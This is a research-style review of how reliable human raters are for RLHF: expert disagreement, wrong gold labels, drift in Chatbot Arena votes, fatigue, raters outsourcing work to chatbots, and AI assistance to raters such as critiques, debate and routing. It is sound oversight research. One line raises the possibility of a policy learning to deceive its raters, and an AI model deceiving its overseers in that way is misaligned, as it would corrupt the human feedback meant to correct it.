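Professionals also have trouble judging good translations. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) measured agreement on error-based scores with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also works for numerical scores. Agreement was well below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Raters agreed less on minor errors than on major ones, and comparisons between good systems increasingly depend on minor errors. The paper reports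 a similar pattern among professional annotators working for Apple in 70 language pairs.

The competition's organisers have responded by making the texts harder and changing the rating method. The report on the 2025 results (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". For 2026, the organisers planned contrastive evaluation, in which raters judge competing translations against one another (WMT, 2026). Almaghout and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which raters who marked two translations together agreed more about which was better than raters who marked them separately. The effort is large. *In the Blind*, a 2026 paper by one of the entrants, analyses WMT data covering 383 raters, 48 systems and 561,481 marked errors.

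### When experts disagree

Outside translation, few recent studies have experts and non-experts judge the same outputs. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) reports a small one. Mao, acting as the non-expert, and a professional annotation team each read the abstracts of later astronomy papers and judged whether those papers had answered, partly addressed, posed again or ignored each of 90 research questions. They agreed on fewer than half of the questions, with a kappa of 0.17.

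The non-expert was more generous, judging that later papers had ignored 9 of the questions, compared with 24 for the team. But one person and one team are too few to show whether the difference came from expertise or personal strictness. Mao mainly blames the categories, which left each reader to decide how much progress counts as an answer. If Mao is right, replacing the non-expert with an astronomer would not have solved the problem.

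The raters in EuroExec were all experts, yet they often disagreed. Two experts in the relevant field independently ranked six AI models' answers to each question, and the correlation between their rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.34. Ignoring ties, they put a given pair of answers in the same order about 67% of the time, or (1 + 0.34)/2. Asking the experts specific questions helped, but not enough to make one expert's verdict reliable. When Arnal and colleagues ranked the answers by how many checklist items each expert ticked, tau rose to 0.43, or agreement on about 72% of pairs.

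Averaging removed much of the disagreement. About 100 questions were enough to distinguish each model from the next in the ranking. A developer could therefore trust these experts' overall ranking of models, while treating any single verdict as weak evidence about the answer being judged.

In *TASTE*, experts barely agreed until the researchers selected the clearest cases. The experts' initial preferences matched those of colleagues 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards when measured against colleagues from a different discussion. But it made the experts' confidence more informative. When an expert reported strong confidence after discussion, agreement was 68%, although this rests on only 65 comparisons.

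For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree about which proposal was better 77% of the time. For this estimate, they took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen other researcher, because often no other researcher had scored both. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

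The 77% agreement comes from hand-picked clear cases, so it overstates how well researchers agree on proposals in general. If the labels and the colleagues' choices are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, 77% agreement means that each is right about 87% of the time, so even a flawless judge would appear to be wrong on about 13% of the pairs. The same calculation for the initial 53% agreement gives an accuracy of only 62%.

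### When the gold label is wrong

When a gold label comes from a single expert, there is no disagreement to reveal a mistake, and a strong model may be right where the expert is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers at first marked several answers by the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, as wrong. They then consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. The agent's answer was right in every one of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

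Mistakes in gold labels do more damage as the policy improves. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, on questions where two wrong answers rarely match. The table shows how a perfect rater would appear on 1,000 answers.

| | Policy wrong on 30% of questions | Policy wrong on 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the labels mark wrong | 300 | 20 |
| Right answers that the labels mark wrong | 35 | 49 |
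| The perfect rater's apparent false approval rate | 10% | 71% |

The perfect rater accepts every right answer, but the developer counts an approval as false when a right answer has a bad label. Late in training, these false approvals outnumber the policy's real mistakes. The rater's apparent accuracy falls only from 96.5% to 95.1%. A developer who sees the rise in false approvals might dismiss a good rater or conclude that the policy has learned to deceive people.

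In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review AI models' apparent failures on six sets of physics questions. On three sets drawn from public sources, the physicists reviewed 152 cases where a strong model had seemingly failed every attempt, and found the model at fault in four. In many of the other cases, an automatic grader had marked a right answer wrong because it was written in a different form. But on one of the three sets, 18 of 22 cases came from a flawed question or reference solution.

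Another set consisted of 50 expert-written questions on condensed matter theory. After the physicists fixed 29 questions and discarded one, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 61% to 87%.

Reviewing only the disputed answers saves effort, and label errors are easiest to find there. But this can only raise the model's score, because when the model and the label share a mistake, the answer is marked right and nobody rechecks it. A fair audit would also review a random sample of the answers marked right.

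The risk of shared mistakes grows when the reference comes from a model. In WMT's 2026 task of predicting translation quality, the reference translations are machine outputs that people have corrected or that software has selected and reviewed. If a corrector misses a subtle error, it stays in the reference and counts in favour of any system that makes the same error.

### Hiring specialists and paying for time

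When general raters lack the knowledge to judge, the obvious response is to replace them with specialists. Popov and colleagues recruited professional translators with degrees in linguistics or translation, tested and interviewed them, and paid them double the in-house evaluators' hourly wage. The professionals also took about 2.6 times as long, so each translated passage cost roughly five times as much.

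For the same money, the developer could have had five in-house evaluators check the passage. If each independently found 52% of the professionals' errors, together they would find 97%. If they all missed the same errors for lack of training, the five would find no more than one evaluator would alone. The actual figure is probably in between, and a pilot study could estimate it by counting how many new errors each extra evaluator finds. Specialists are worth the higher price mainly where general evaluators miss the same errors.

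Time is the larger burden when answers are long. In EuroExec, the answers averaged about 7,500 words, and an expert needed around five hours to judge the six answers to one question. With two experts per question, the project took more than 4,000 hours. Arnal and colleagues paid the experts a fixed monthly sum based on early-career professional salaries in each country.

The *TASTE* researchers had far less time. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, which comes to ten minutes per proposal. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too little to form a considered opinion. The lack of time may help explain the misreadings, but it probably doesn't explain the disagreements over values.

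Developers can also give each task to someone in the right field. Ansari and colleagues matched every problem to a physicist in its subfield, but they had the people and expertise to audit only 56 of the 70 challenges in one set. Some researchers in *TASTE* rated proposals outside their speciality, and Baig and colleagues recommend organising future work around narrower areas of expertise.

Routing work to raters by field leaves fewer raters in each one, which makes it harder to find a second rater to check the first. Developers could have some raters cover neighbouring fields so that a second rater is available.

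Some developers have instead moved away from human labels. Cohere, an AI company, trained a model on human labels alone to find translation errors, and the results were only marginally better than its baseline. *North Small Translate* (2026) suggests that inconsistent labels may have been the reason, and the company switched to labels from a strong AI judge. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes an AI judge that finds translation errors as well as experts do, for about a twentieth of the cost. But developers still need expert labels to check that a judge is accurate and that it remains accurate on harder material.

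### Is checking easier than producing?

RLHF depends on raters recognising good work that they might not have been able to produce. They can supervise a policy well beyond their own ability if checking work stays much easier than producing it. Otherwise, hiring better specialists only delays the point at which raters can no longer judge the policy's work.

Work in physics gives some support to the hopeful view. Chandra and colleagues asked for problems whose answers were simple to verify and hard to guess, and most of the answers are numbers. Solving one may take an expert a day, but comparing two numbers takes moments. When the numbers differ, the expert also knows to look again, which is how the physicists found errors in their own solutions. Rejecting an answer can be even easier, since one decisive mistake is enough.

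Comparing an answer with a known solution takes moments only because an expert has already spent a day solving the problem. In training, it's possible that nobody has done so. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official solutions for one set of challenges, so their physicists had to derive the answers themselves, and checking an answer took at least as much skill as producing one.

Thorough checking can be slow even when the rater has the source text. Popov and colleagues' passages averaged about 35 tokens, yet the professionals typically spent six minutes on each translation, perhaps not much less than they would have needed to write their own. They spent some of that time classifying errors, which an ordinary rater wouldn't have to do. A research proposal takes even longer to check conclusively, because that requires carrying out the research.

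People may also be unable to check a model's work even when checking it is easier than producing it. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, but one agent solved nearly all of them for under $3 each. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects that people will be unable to evaluate highly capable systems on some high-stakes tasks.

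The evidence favours neither view for all tasks. Checking an answer should stay easier than producing it when the answer comes with something a person can test without redoing the work, as with a computer-checked proof. For long reports and research plans, checking is already only slightly easier, and experts may disagree about an answer even after spending hours judging it.

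## How the raters themselves change

Even experts doing familiar work may judge the same answer differently in September than they did in March. Their standards may have risen, practice may have improved their judgment, or they may be tired. Any of these can change the share of answers that raters reject, so that figure alone doesn't reveal the cause. A developer who knows which answers are right can learn more by looking at both kinds of mistake:

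| What changed in the rater | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Higher standards | Fewer | More |
| More skill, through practice | Fewer | Fewer |
| Less skill, through fatigue | More | More |
| Less willingness to object, also a possible effect of fatigue | More | Fewer |

The evidence is strongest for rising standards, although it comes from volunteers on a public website, not paid raters. Studies of fatigue have conflicting results, and most of them look at other kinds of work, such as reading mammograms or marking exams.

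### Harsher votes on unchanged models

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison site of the same name, where a visitor writes a prompt and reads answers from two anonymous models. The visitor then votes for one answer, calls it a tie or clicks "both are bad", and only afterwards learns which models wrote the answers.

Chen and colleagues used the site's records to study votes on models that had stayed the same. They kept only pairs in which each model either was a dated vendor release or had a single published set of weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

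For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). Most pairs were on the site for only a few months, so this trend combines many short, overlapping records. But fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in mid-2023 and at least 50 in 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

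The models on the site improved quickly. By the site's ratings, a model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters chose "both are bad" in 19.4% of all votes on the site in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Voters' demands seem to have risen about as fast as the models improved.

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of a vote. The voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q(A) and q(B), and has a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter clicks "both are bad" when

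max(q(A), q(B)) < r

and otherwise prefers the better answer. Suppose a voter sees one answer as worth 6 points and the other as worth 5. With a threshold of 4, the voter picks the first. With a threshold of 7, the voter rejects both, while still thinking the first is better. The outcome is the same if the threshold stays at 4 but the voter reads more closely and finds flaws that lower the answers to 3 and 2. The records can't distinguish a higher threshold from closer reading.

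In this model, a voter can reject more answers without changing their mind about which is better. The 2024 votes fit that prediction. "Both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points between January and August, while the stronger model's share of the votes that chose one answer over the other stayed at about two thirds. (The 95% confidence interval for the change in that share runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points.) In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points before partly recovering, but there were far fewer votes then.

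A change in who was voting can't explain the whole trend. Among voters Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When they compared the same voter's verdicts on the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though this estimate rests on only 11,642 votes. New voters also arrived with higher standards. The chance that a new voter's first vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points a month.

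Seeing one excellent answer doesn't seem to make people judge the next one more harshly. The strength of the models in a voter's previous comparison had almost no effect on the next vote. This fits the idea that people's standards build up slowly from everything they have seen, including chatbots used elsewhere. But the average quality of the site's models rose in an almost straight line over time, so Chen and colleagues couldn't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

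### Could the prompts have become harder?

Chen and colleagues tested whether any of three factors could account for the trend: voters choose their own prompts, companies can run a fixed model with different settings, and the website changed during the study.

They found little sign that the settings or the website were responsible. The trend was 1.41 points a month for dated versions of OpenAI and Anthropic models and 2.12 for models with published weights. It was 1.16 for models whose settings seemed to have changed little, because their answers stayed about the same length. The website's developers changed the voting page 56 times, but "both are bad" votes rose by 1.03 points a month even between changes.

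Harder prompts are a more serious rival explanation. Adjusting for language, subject, difficulty and conversation length reduced the trend only slightly, to 1.57 points a month, and it was still 1.30 on easy prompts in English. But the records contain no prompt text, and the recorded features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. People who have learned what chatbots can do may write prompts that are harder in ways these features don't capture.

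The stable comparisons don't rule out harder prompts as a cause, because a harder prompt can make both answers worse without changing which is better. The results for individual voters don't rule them out either, since the same person can write harder prompts over time. Chen and colleagues calculate that prompts would have to explain about 23% of the variation in votes to account for the whole trend, assuming their unrecorded features changed as much over time as the recorded ones. This seems unlikely, so changes in voters' own standards are probably the main cause, though harder prompts may explain part of the trend.

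Arena has two other limits as evidence about RLHF. It identifies voters by network address, so it may count several people in an office as one voter, or one person with a phone and a laptop as two. Its voters are also volunteers, while paid raters work under instructions and checks that might keep their standards steadier.

### Why scores are affected more than comparisons

If paid raters became harsher at Arena's rate, a developer could easily miss a policy's improvement. Suppose raters reject 30% of the policy's answers in January and would reject only 20% of its July answers by the same standards. Six months of drift would add about 10 points, so the raters would reject about 30% in July and the developer would see no progress.

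Training would suffer as well as measurement. A reward model trained on the January and July verdicts together would score the two sets of answers about equally, although the July answers are better. So it would give the policy less reward for keeping the improvements it had made. Chen and colleagues point out that labels from different periods reflect different standards, whether they are ratings or verdicts of acceptable or unacceptable.

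Comparisons largely avoid this problem because the rater holds both answers to the same standard. Developers therefore have good reason to keep comparisons from earlier rounds but trust old scores less. Many developers also ask raters how much better the preferred answer is, though, and a rater's idea of "significantly better" could drift too. If a developer trains only on the stronger preferences, as Meta did for Llama 3, that drift would change which pairs it uses.

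Harsher verdicts can be justified. If users have come to expect more from chatbots, a developer may want raters to expect more too. And if raters read more closely late in training, the early labels are less accurate. But for a question with a fixed answer, such as whether a program works, any change in standards is an error.

### What practice improves

People quickly become faster at a new rating task. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that the time people took to label a tweet fell over roughly the first 25 tweets. Practice can also improve accuracy, which rose from 75.1% to 82.7% among raters in a Google DeepMind experiment. A developer who counts a new rater's first few dozen verdicts as practice will therefore lose little and may avoid some of the worst labels.

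Experience may also change how strict people are, and not always in the direction seen on Arena. Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024), in *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal*, studied 104 raters who marked a Finnish speaking exam between 2009 and 2019, and found that they became slightly more lenient with experience. Exam candidates don't improve from year to year the way AI models do, so these raters may have had no reason to expect more.

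Practice can also make raters more consistent without making them agree. Essay markers tend to become more consistent with themselves as they gain experience, but not necessarily with one another. Two experienced raters may have developed firm but different views of what "helpful" means.

### Fatigue within a session

Fatigue in this kind of work has been a concern since the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on a shift. Laboratory experiments later found the same pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Some rules now require a break every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening.

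The largest study of the effect in real work found no such decline. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 360 experts read the mammograms of about 1.07 million women. The share of cancers they caught didn't change over 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most experts over two hours. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, almost entirely because of fewer false alarms, and their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

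Easier cases late in the session don't explain this. For about half the women, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the experts became less willing to recall a woman, as people do when errors are rare, rather than better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. They stopped recalling the most doubtful cases, so they missed few or no additional cancers.

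Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists in which false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the number of cancers caught also fell by 5%. A rater of AI outputs who becomes less willing to object could likewise stop rejecting many good answers or start missing serious errors, depending on how strict they were at first.

Other studies have found that tired people are less accurate. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes an experiment in which 40 radiologists and trainees looked for fractures in the same kind of images before and after a normal day's work. Their accuracy, measured as the chance that a reader would find an image with a fracture more suspicious than one without, fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

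Marking spoken English is closer to what RLHF raters do, since it requires judging quality against written criteria. In *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014) assigned 72 raters to four schedules with different day and session lengths. The raters scored about 14,000 recordings, including 5,446 whose correct scores the researchers already knew. On average, raters with shorter days or sessions were more accurate, consistent and productive. Those who worked six hours in three two-hour sessions were the most accurate and consistent, although accuracy was high overall.

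The mammogram experts worked at their own pace and chose when to stop, so they may have taken breaks before fatigue did much harm. This could explain why they did better than people in laboratory experiments. The speaking raters worked to an assigned schedule. If control over working hours explains the difference, a developer should worry less about raters who set their own hours than about raters with a fixed shift or a quota.

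Few researchers have measured how fatigue affects the labelling of AI training data. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) includes fatigue in a simulation of labelling work. It found no figures for how fatigue affects performance in specific tasks, so it used assumed ones. In one example, a rater's performance falls by 2% at each of several thresholds during the day.

### Decline over weeks

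Raters may lose interest in a project over two months, even if they start each day rested. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. The students worked through seven batches between mid-March and late May. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, measured by a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance.

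Harder tweets don't seem to explain the fall in agreement, since agreement hardly varied with a tweet's length or with how clearly it was in Setswana. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, when their speed had levelled off.

Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that two of the students had begun to label without paying close attention, because their average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. This is weak evidence, because a perfectly attentive rater would average runs of about 1.6 if the tweets came in random order, with labels in the proportions of the finished dataset. Runs would also get longer without any loss of attention if later batches had fewer positive tweets.

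Timing was the best predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. In the last batch, the labels for a tweet were on average more than 20 days apart, probably because the students were busy with deadlines and end-of-semester work. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that people who label a tweet at the same time are in a similar state of mind. The students couldn't see one another's labels in the software, but a kappa of 0.98 on often ambiguous tweets could also mean that they sometimes conferred.

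Without a gold label, nobody can tell whether the students became less accurate or came to interpret the categories differently. Timing, fatigue and batch order also changed together. The study does show that an overall figure can hide a large decline, because agreement across the whole project was 0.76, which is excellent by convention.

### Raters who contradict themselves

People's verdicts also vary for no lasting reason, which makes real changes harder to detect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing but were worded differently, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

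The usual ways of screening raters may not solve this. The inconsistencies persisted among people who had passed attention checks, and traits such as age, politics and personality explained almost none of them.

Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, mostly because those raters had given lower scores. On average, the less consistent half rated prompts 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. The paper concludes that inconsistent raters are biased towards permissiveness. But someone who scores nearly every harmful prompt close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so some raters may have looked consistent only because they were severe. A developer who screens raters for consistency halfway through a project could make the group harsher, then mistake the change for the model getting worse.

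### Raters who hand the work to a chatbot

Raters can also secretly have a chatbot do their work. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had paid crowd workers for written answers, 44 had seen answers they believed a chatbot had written. The figure was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may have missed such answers. The paper also cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers use chatbots to produce text, and another study in which 34% of participants on one platform admitted to using them for open-ended questions.

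These figures concern writing, so the share of RLHF raters who let a chatbot choose between two answers could be higher or lower. Chatbot use would also be harder to detect among these raters, because the researchers relied mostly on suspicious writing style and unusually fast work, and a click on "A" or "B" leaves no writing to examine. Asking raters to explain their choices would give developers some text to check, but raters could use a chatbot to write the explanations too.

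If several raters consulted the same chatbot, they would agree more often, and their work might look better. The developer would then be training the policy on a chatbot's judgments while believing they were human. To look for this, the developer could run popular chatbots on the same items and check whether a rater's votes match a chatbot's even where the chatbot is known to be wrong.

Researchers usually rely on warnings and attention checks, and about a third of those who took precautions disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues note that workers can easily get around such measures and that a warning may even give them the idea. Better pay and a longer working relationship might reduce the temptation, but the survey didn't test either.

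### Repeating the same items

The saved outputs that a crossed design mixes into later rounds can also serve as reference items for correcting current scores. The correction is

adjusted score = current score − (reference items' score now − reference items' score at the start)

Suppose raters reject 28% of the policy's new answers, and their rejection rate on the reference items has risen from 15% at the start to 25% now. Subtracting that 10-point rise gives an adjusted rejection rate of 18% for the new answers. The reference items don't need gold labels for this, because the developer only needs to know whether the verdicts have changed.

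Chen and colleagues tested a version of this on 18 Arena models. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift using only pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted the drift from the votes on the model's own pairs. The average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, and afterwards only three did. The correction works just as well if harder prompts caused part of the drift, as long as they affected all the models about equally.

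RLHF developers could go further than Arena by keeping the prompts and answers fixed as well as the models. If raters reject about 20% of the reference items, developers would need about 400 independent verdicts a month to estimate each month's rejection rate to within about 4 points. At that sample size, a drift as fast as Arena's would take three or four months to detect.

The most informative items are close to the borderline, because raters will go on accepting an excellent answer and rejecting a terrible one even if their standards rise considerably. Saved answers from the first round may all look unacceptable by the tenth, so the developer will need to add newer ones before the old ones stop being useful. Raters may also remember an item and repeat their earlier verdict, which would hide a change in their standards.

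Subtracting the drift is a mistake if raters have become harsher because they now notice real errors. Reference items with gold labels can show whether this has happened, because more skilled raters will reject more of the wrong items without rejecting more of the right ones.

### Breaks, schedules and retraining

Breaks make people feel less tired, but whether they improve accuracy is less clear. In *Take a break*, Partridge, Taib and colleagues (2023) had 45 mammogram readers examine 40 cases over nearly two hours. Those who could take a break every 40 minutes reported less fatigue than the others (33% against 44%), and their blinking showed fewer signs of it. Both groups were 87% accurate. Among readers without a break, the median share of cancers found fell from 100% in the first half of the session to 90% in the second, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers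 hadn't assigned breaks at random.

A break can even have a small drawback. In the study by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, experts who returned after 20 minutes or more went back to recalling more healthy women, and they recalled the most at the start of the day. The researchers recommend letting experts choose how long to work instead of imposing a limit. Raters paid by the item might choose to work too long, so this advice may not suit every RLHF project.

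Some annotation projects set limits anyway. For *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a dataset of 3,000 Bengali memes, annotators worked in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes with breaks of 10 to 15 minutes and labelled at most 40 to 50 memes a day. The project set the daily limit because annotators said that beyond it they paid less attention and struggled with fine distinctions, especially about sarcasm and offensiveness. It didn't compare this schedule with any other.

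Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest giving raters a short window in which to finish each batch. This would probably raise agreement, but if the window falls when all the raters are tired, such as on a Friday afternoon, they may also make the same mistakes. Giving each rater the items in a different order would at least keep them from all being tired on the same items.

Retraining seems to have a limited effect on how strict people are. *Marking consistency over time* (Pinot de Moira, Massey and colleagues, 2002) cites a ten-year study in which most judges' leniency stayed the same despite retraining. Exam boards therefore sometimes add marks to a strict but consistent marker's scores instead of trying to change the marker. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* (2009) notes that this correction no longer works if the marker receives feedback halfway through and changes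 their behaviour. A developer who retrains raters should record the date and estimate each rater's strictness separately before and after it.

### Rotating raters

Periodically replacing some raters could bring in people who are neither tired of the work nor set in their habits. How much this would help depends on how far long-serving raters drift, and exam markers seem to drift very little. Pinot de Moira and colleagues found that any tendency for markers to become more severe over the two or three weeks after training was very small, although senior examiners in England believed that marking became less accurate. The researchers suspected that supervisors had a false impression because they checked the worst markers most often towards the end. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay scoring in a large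 American testing programme became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect was less than one point on tests with a range of more than 400.

Larger changes may come early in a marker's work. *DRIFT happens, sometimes* examines five sittings of a practical exam and finds that candidates scored earlier appeared to get an advantage, while later candidates were neither helped nor harmed. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, found that essay markers drifted towards the average during marking. If new raters need time to settle, frequent rotation would keep more of the group unsettled.

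Rotation also reduces the skill of the rater pool. Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou found that raters who skipped marking sessions were more likely to become inconsistent, which they attribute to losing touch with the other raters. New recruits may also be worse than the people they replace. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a project on paraphrases in news interviews, reports that people recruited later passed fewer quality checks and took longer. The researchers couldn't explain why, and they hired everyone at once for their later studies.

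New raters would not bring back the standards of the first round either. On Arena, newcomers' first votes were 1.25 points harsher for each month later that they joined, about two thirds of the monthly rise among continuing voters. If RLHF raters are similar, replacing all of them every month would leave most of the drift in place, because the new raters have also been using better chatbots.

None of these studies tested rotation in RLHF, so the evidence for or against it comes from exams, one annotation project and a public voting site. On that evidence, a developer would do better to keep most of its experienced raters and correct for drift with reference items. It could still add a few new raters each round to stand in for early raters in the crossed design.

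## Giving raters AI help

Correcting for drift makes verdicts from different months comparable, but it doesn't help raters find errors they miss. Researchers have therefore tried giving raters an AI assistant. In experiments, this has raised people's accuracy by several percentage points in some settings and made no difference or lowered it in others. It has worked best when raters received material they could check, on tasks where they could still catch errors the AI missed. Such tasks become scarcer as models improve, so help that works early in training may fail later.

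### The forms of help

Suppose a rater has to decide whether a chatbot's answer about a medicine is accurate. An AI assistant could search the web and show the rater relevant quotations (retrieved evidence). It could point out that the dose looks too high (a critique), or call the answer inaccurate (a suggested verdict). Two assistants could argue for opposite verdicts, which researchers call debate. The developer could have a model split the task into smaller questions, such as one about the dose and one about side effects, and give raters only the ones the model can't answer confidently.

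Another option is to divide the items between people and an AI rater. With routing by confidence, the AI rater judges every item, and people judge only those where its confidence is low. The aim is what researchers call complementarity, where people and AI together are more accurate than either alone.

OpenAI did some of the best-known early work on critiques, which Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) summarise in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In 2022, one of its teams found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics. In 2024, another team found that critiques helped people find mistakes in code, although the critics sometimes invented errors. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that the 2024 critic outperformed individual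 people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

Invented errors do more damage as real ones become rarer. Suppose the rater described earlier, who catches 80% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, gets help from a critic. The critic points out half of the errors the rater misses, but also invents an error in 5% of the right answers, and the rater believes half of the invented errors. In the early batch of 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, the critic helps the rater catch 30 more errors but makes the rater reject about 16 more right answers. In the late batch, with 30 wrong answers, the critic helps the rater catch only 3 more errors and makes the rater reject about 22 more right answers.

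### Checking facts with an assistant

Jain, Bridgers and their colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both routing and assistance on 1,918 factual sentences. The sentences came from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict became the gold label.

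The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

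The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. The 475 people who checked the same sentences without help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote (an appendix gives 84.7% for the vote). But people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. Their majority vote was right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%. Using people's verdicts there and the AI's everywhere else raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain from routing is

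gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those items)

Here people judged 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on them, which raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same data on which they measured this gain, so the gain may be slightly inflated, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

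They then tested nine forms of assistance on the sentences the AI was unsure about. Each form went to a different group of about 72 people, and another group worked without help. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the ten groups. The figure marked "about" is derived from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
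|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning often followed them when they were wrong. This is over-reliance, because the raters would have done better alone in those cases. They gained about 15 points where the AI was right and lost about 16 where it was wrong. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

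At those rates, showing the AI's verdict raises a rater's accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. Most AI raters would easily exceed that threshold. But where the AI is nearly always right, the developer could use its verdict directly instead of paying a rater to copy it.

The quotations avoided this problem, probably because they can be accurate and relevant even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. A rater who sees only the quotations has to reach their own conclusion. Raw search results without selected quotations made almost no difference (68.7%), so the AI's selection of quotations seems to have helped.

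The raters had been warned that the assistant could mislead them, but this evidently didn't stop them from relying on it too much. In a separate test, the researchers offered to double people's hourly pay if they were at least 80% accurate. Unaided raters then did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% compared with 61.4%), but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts relied on them as much as before.

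The evidence for quotations is weaker than it looks in the table. They were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023), but with nine comparisons, up to a fifth of such studies would produce at least one result that strong by chance. In a further run, 264 people saw the quotations, and their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. Combining their verdicts with the AI's gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, the study's best result. But this run was open to all previous participants, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

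### When the raters improved

A third wave of experiments with the same pool of people suggests that practice did matter. The 82.7% unaided accuracy mentioned earlier, on all 1,918 sentences, comes from this wave. On the uncertain sentences, unaided raters were now right 74.1% of the time, about the same as raters with quotations in the earlier wave.

Quotations no longer made a significant difference. The fullest form of help, which showed the evidence, reasoning, verdicts and the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. With routing, overall accuracy was 90.3% when raters had no help, 90.5% when they had quotations and 88.9% when they had the fullest help.

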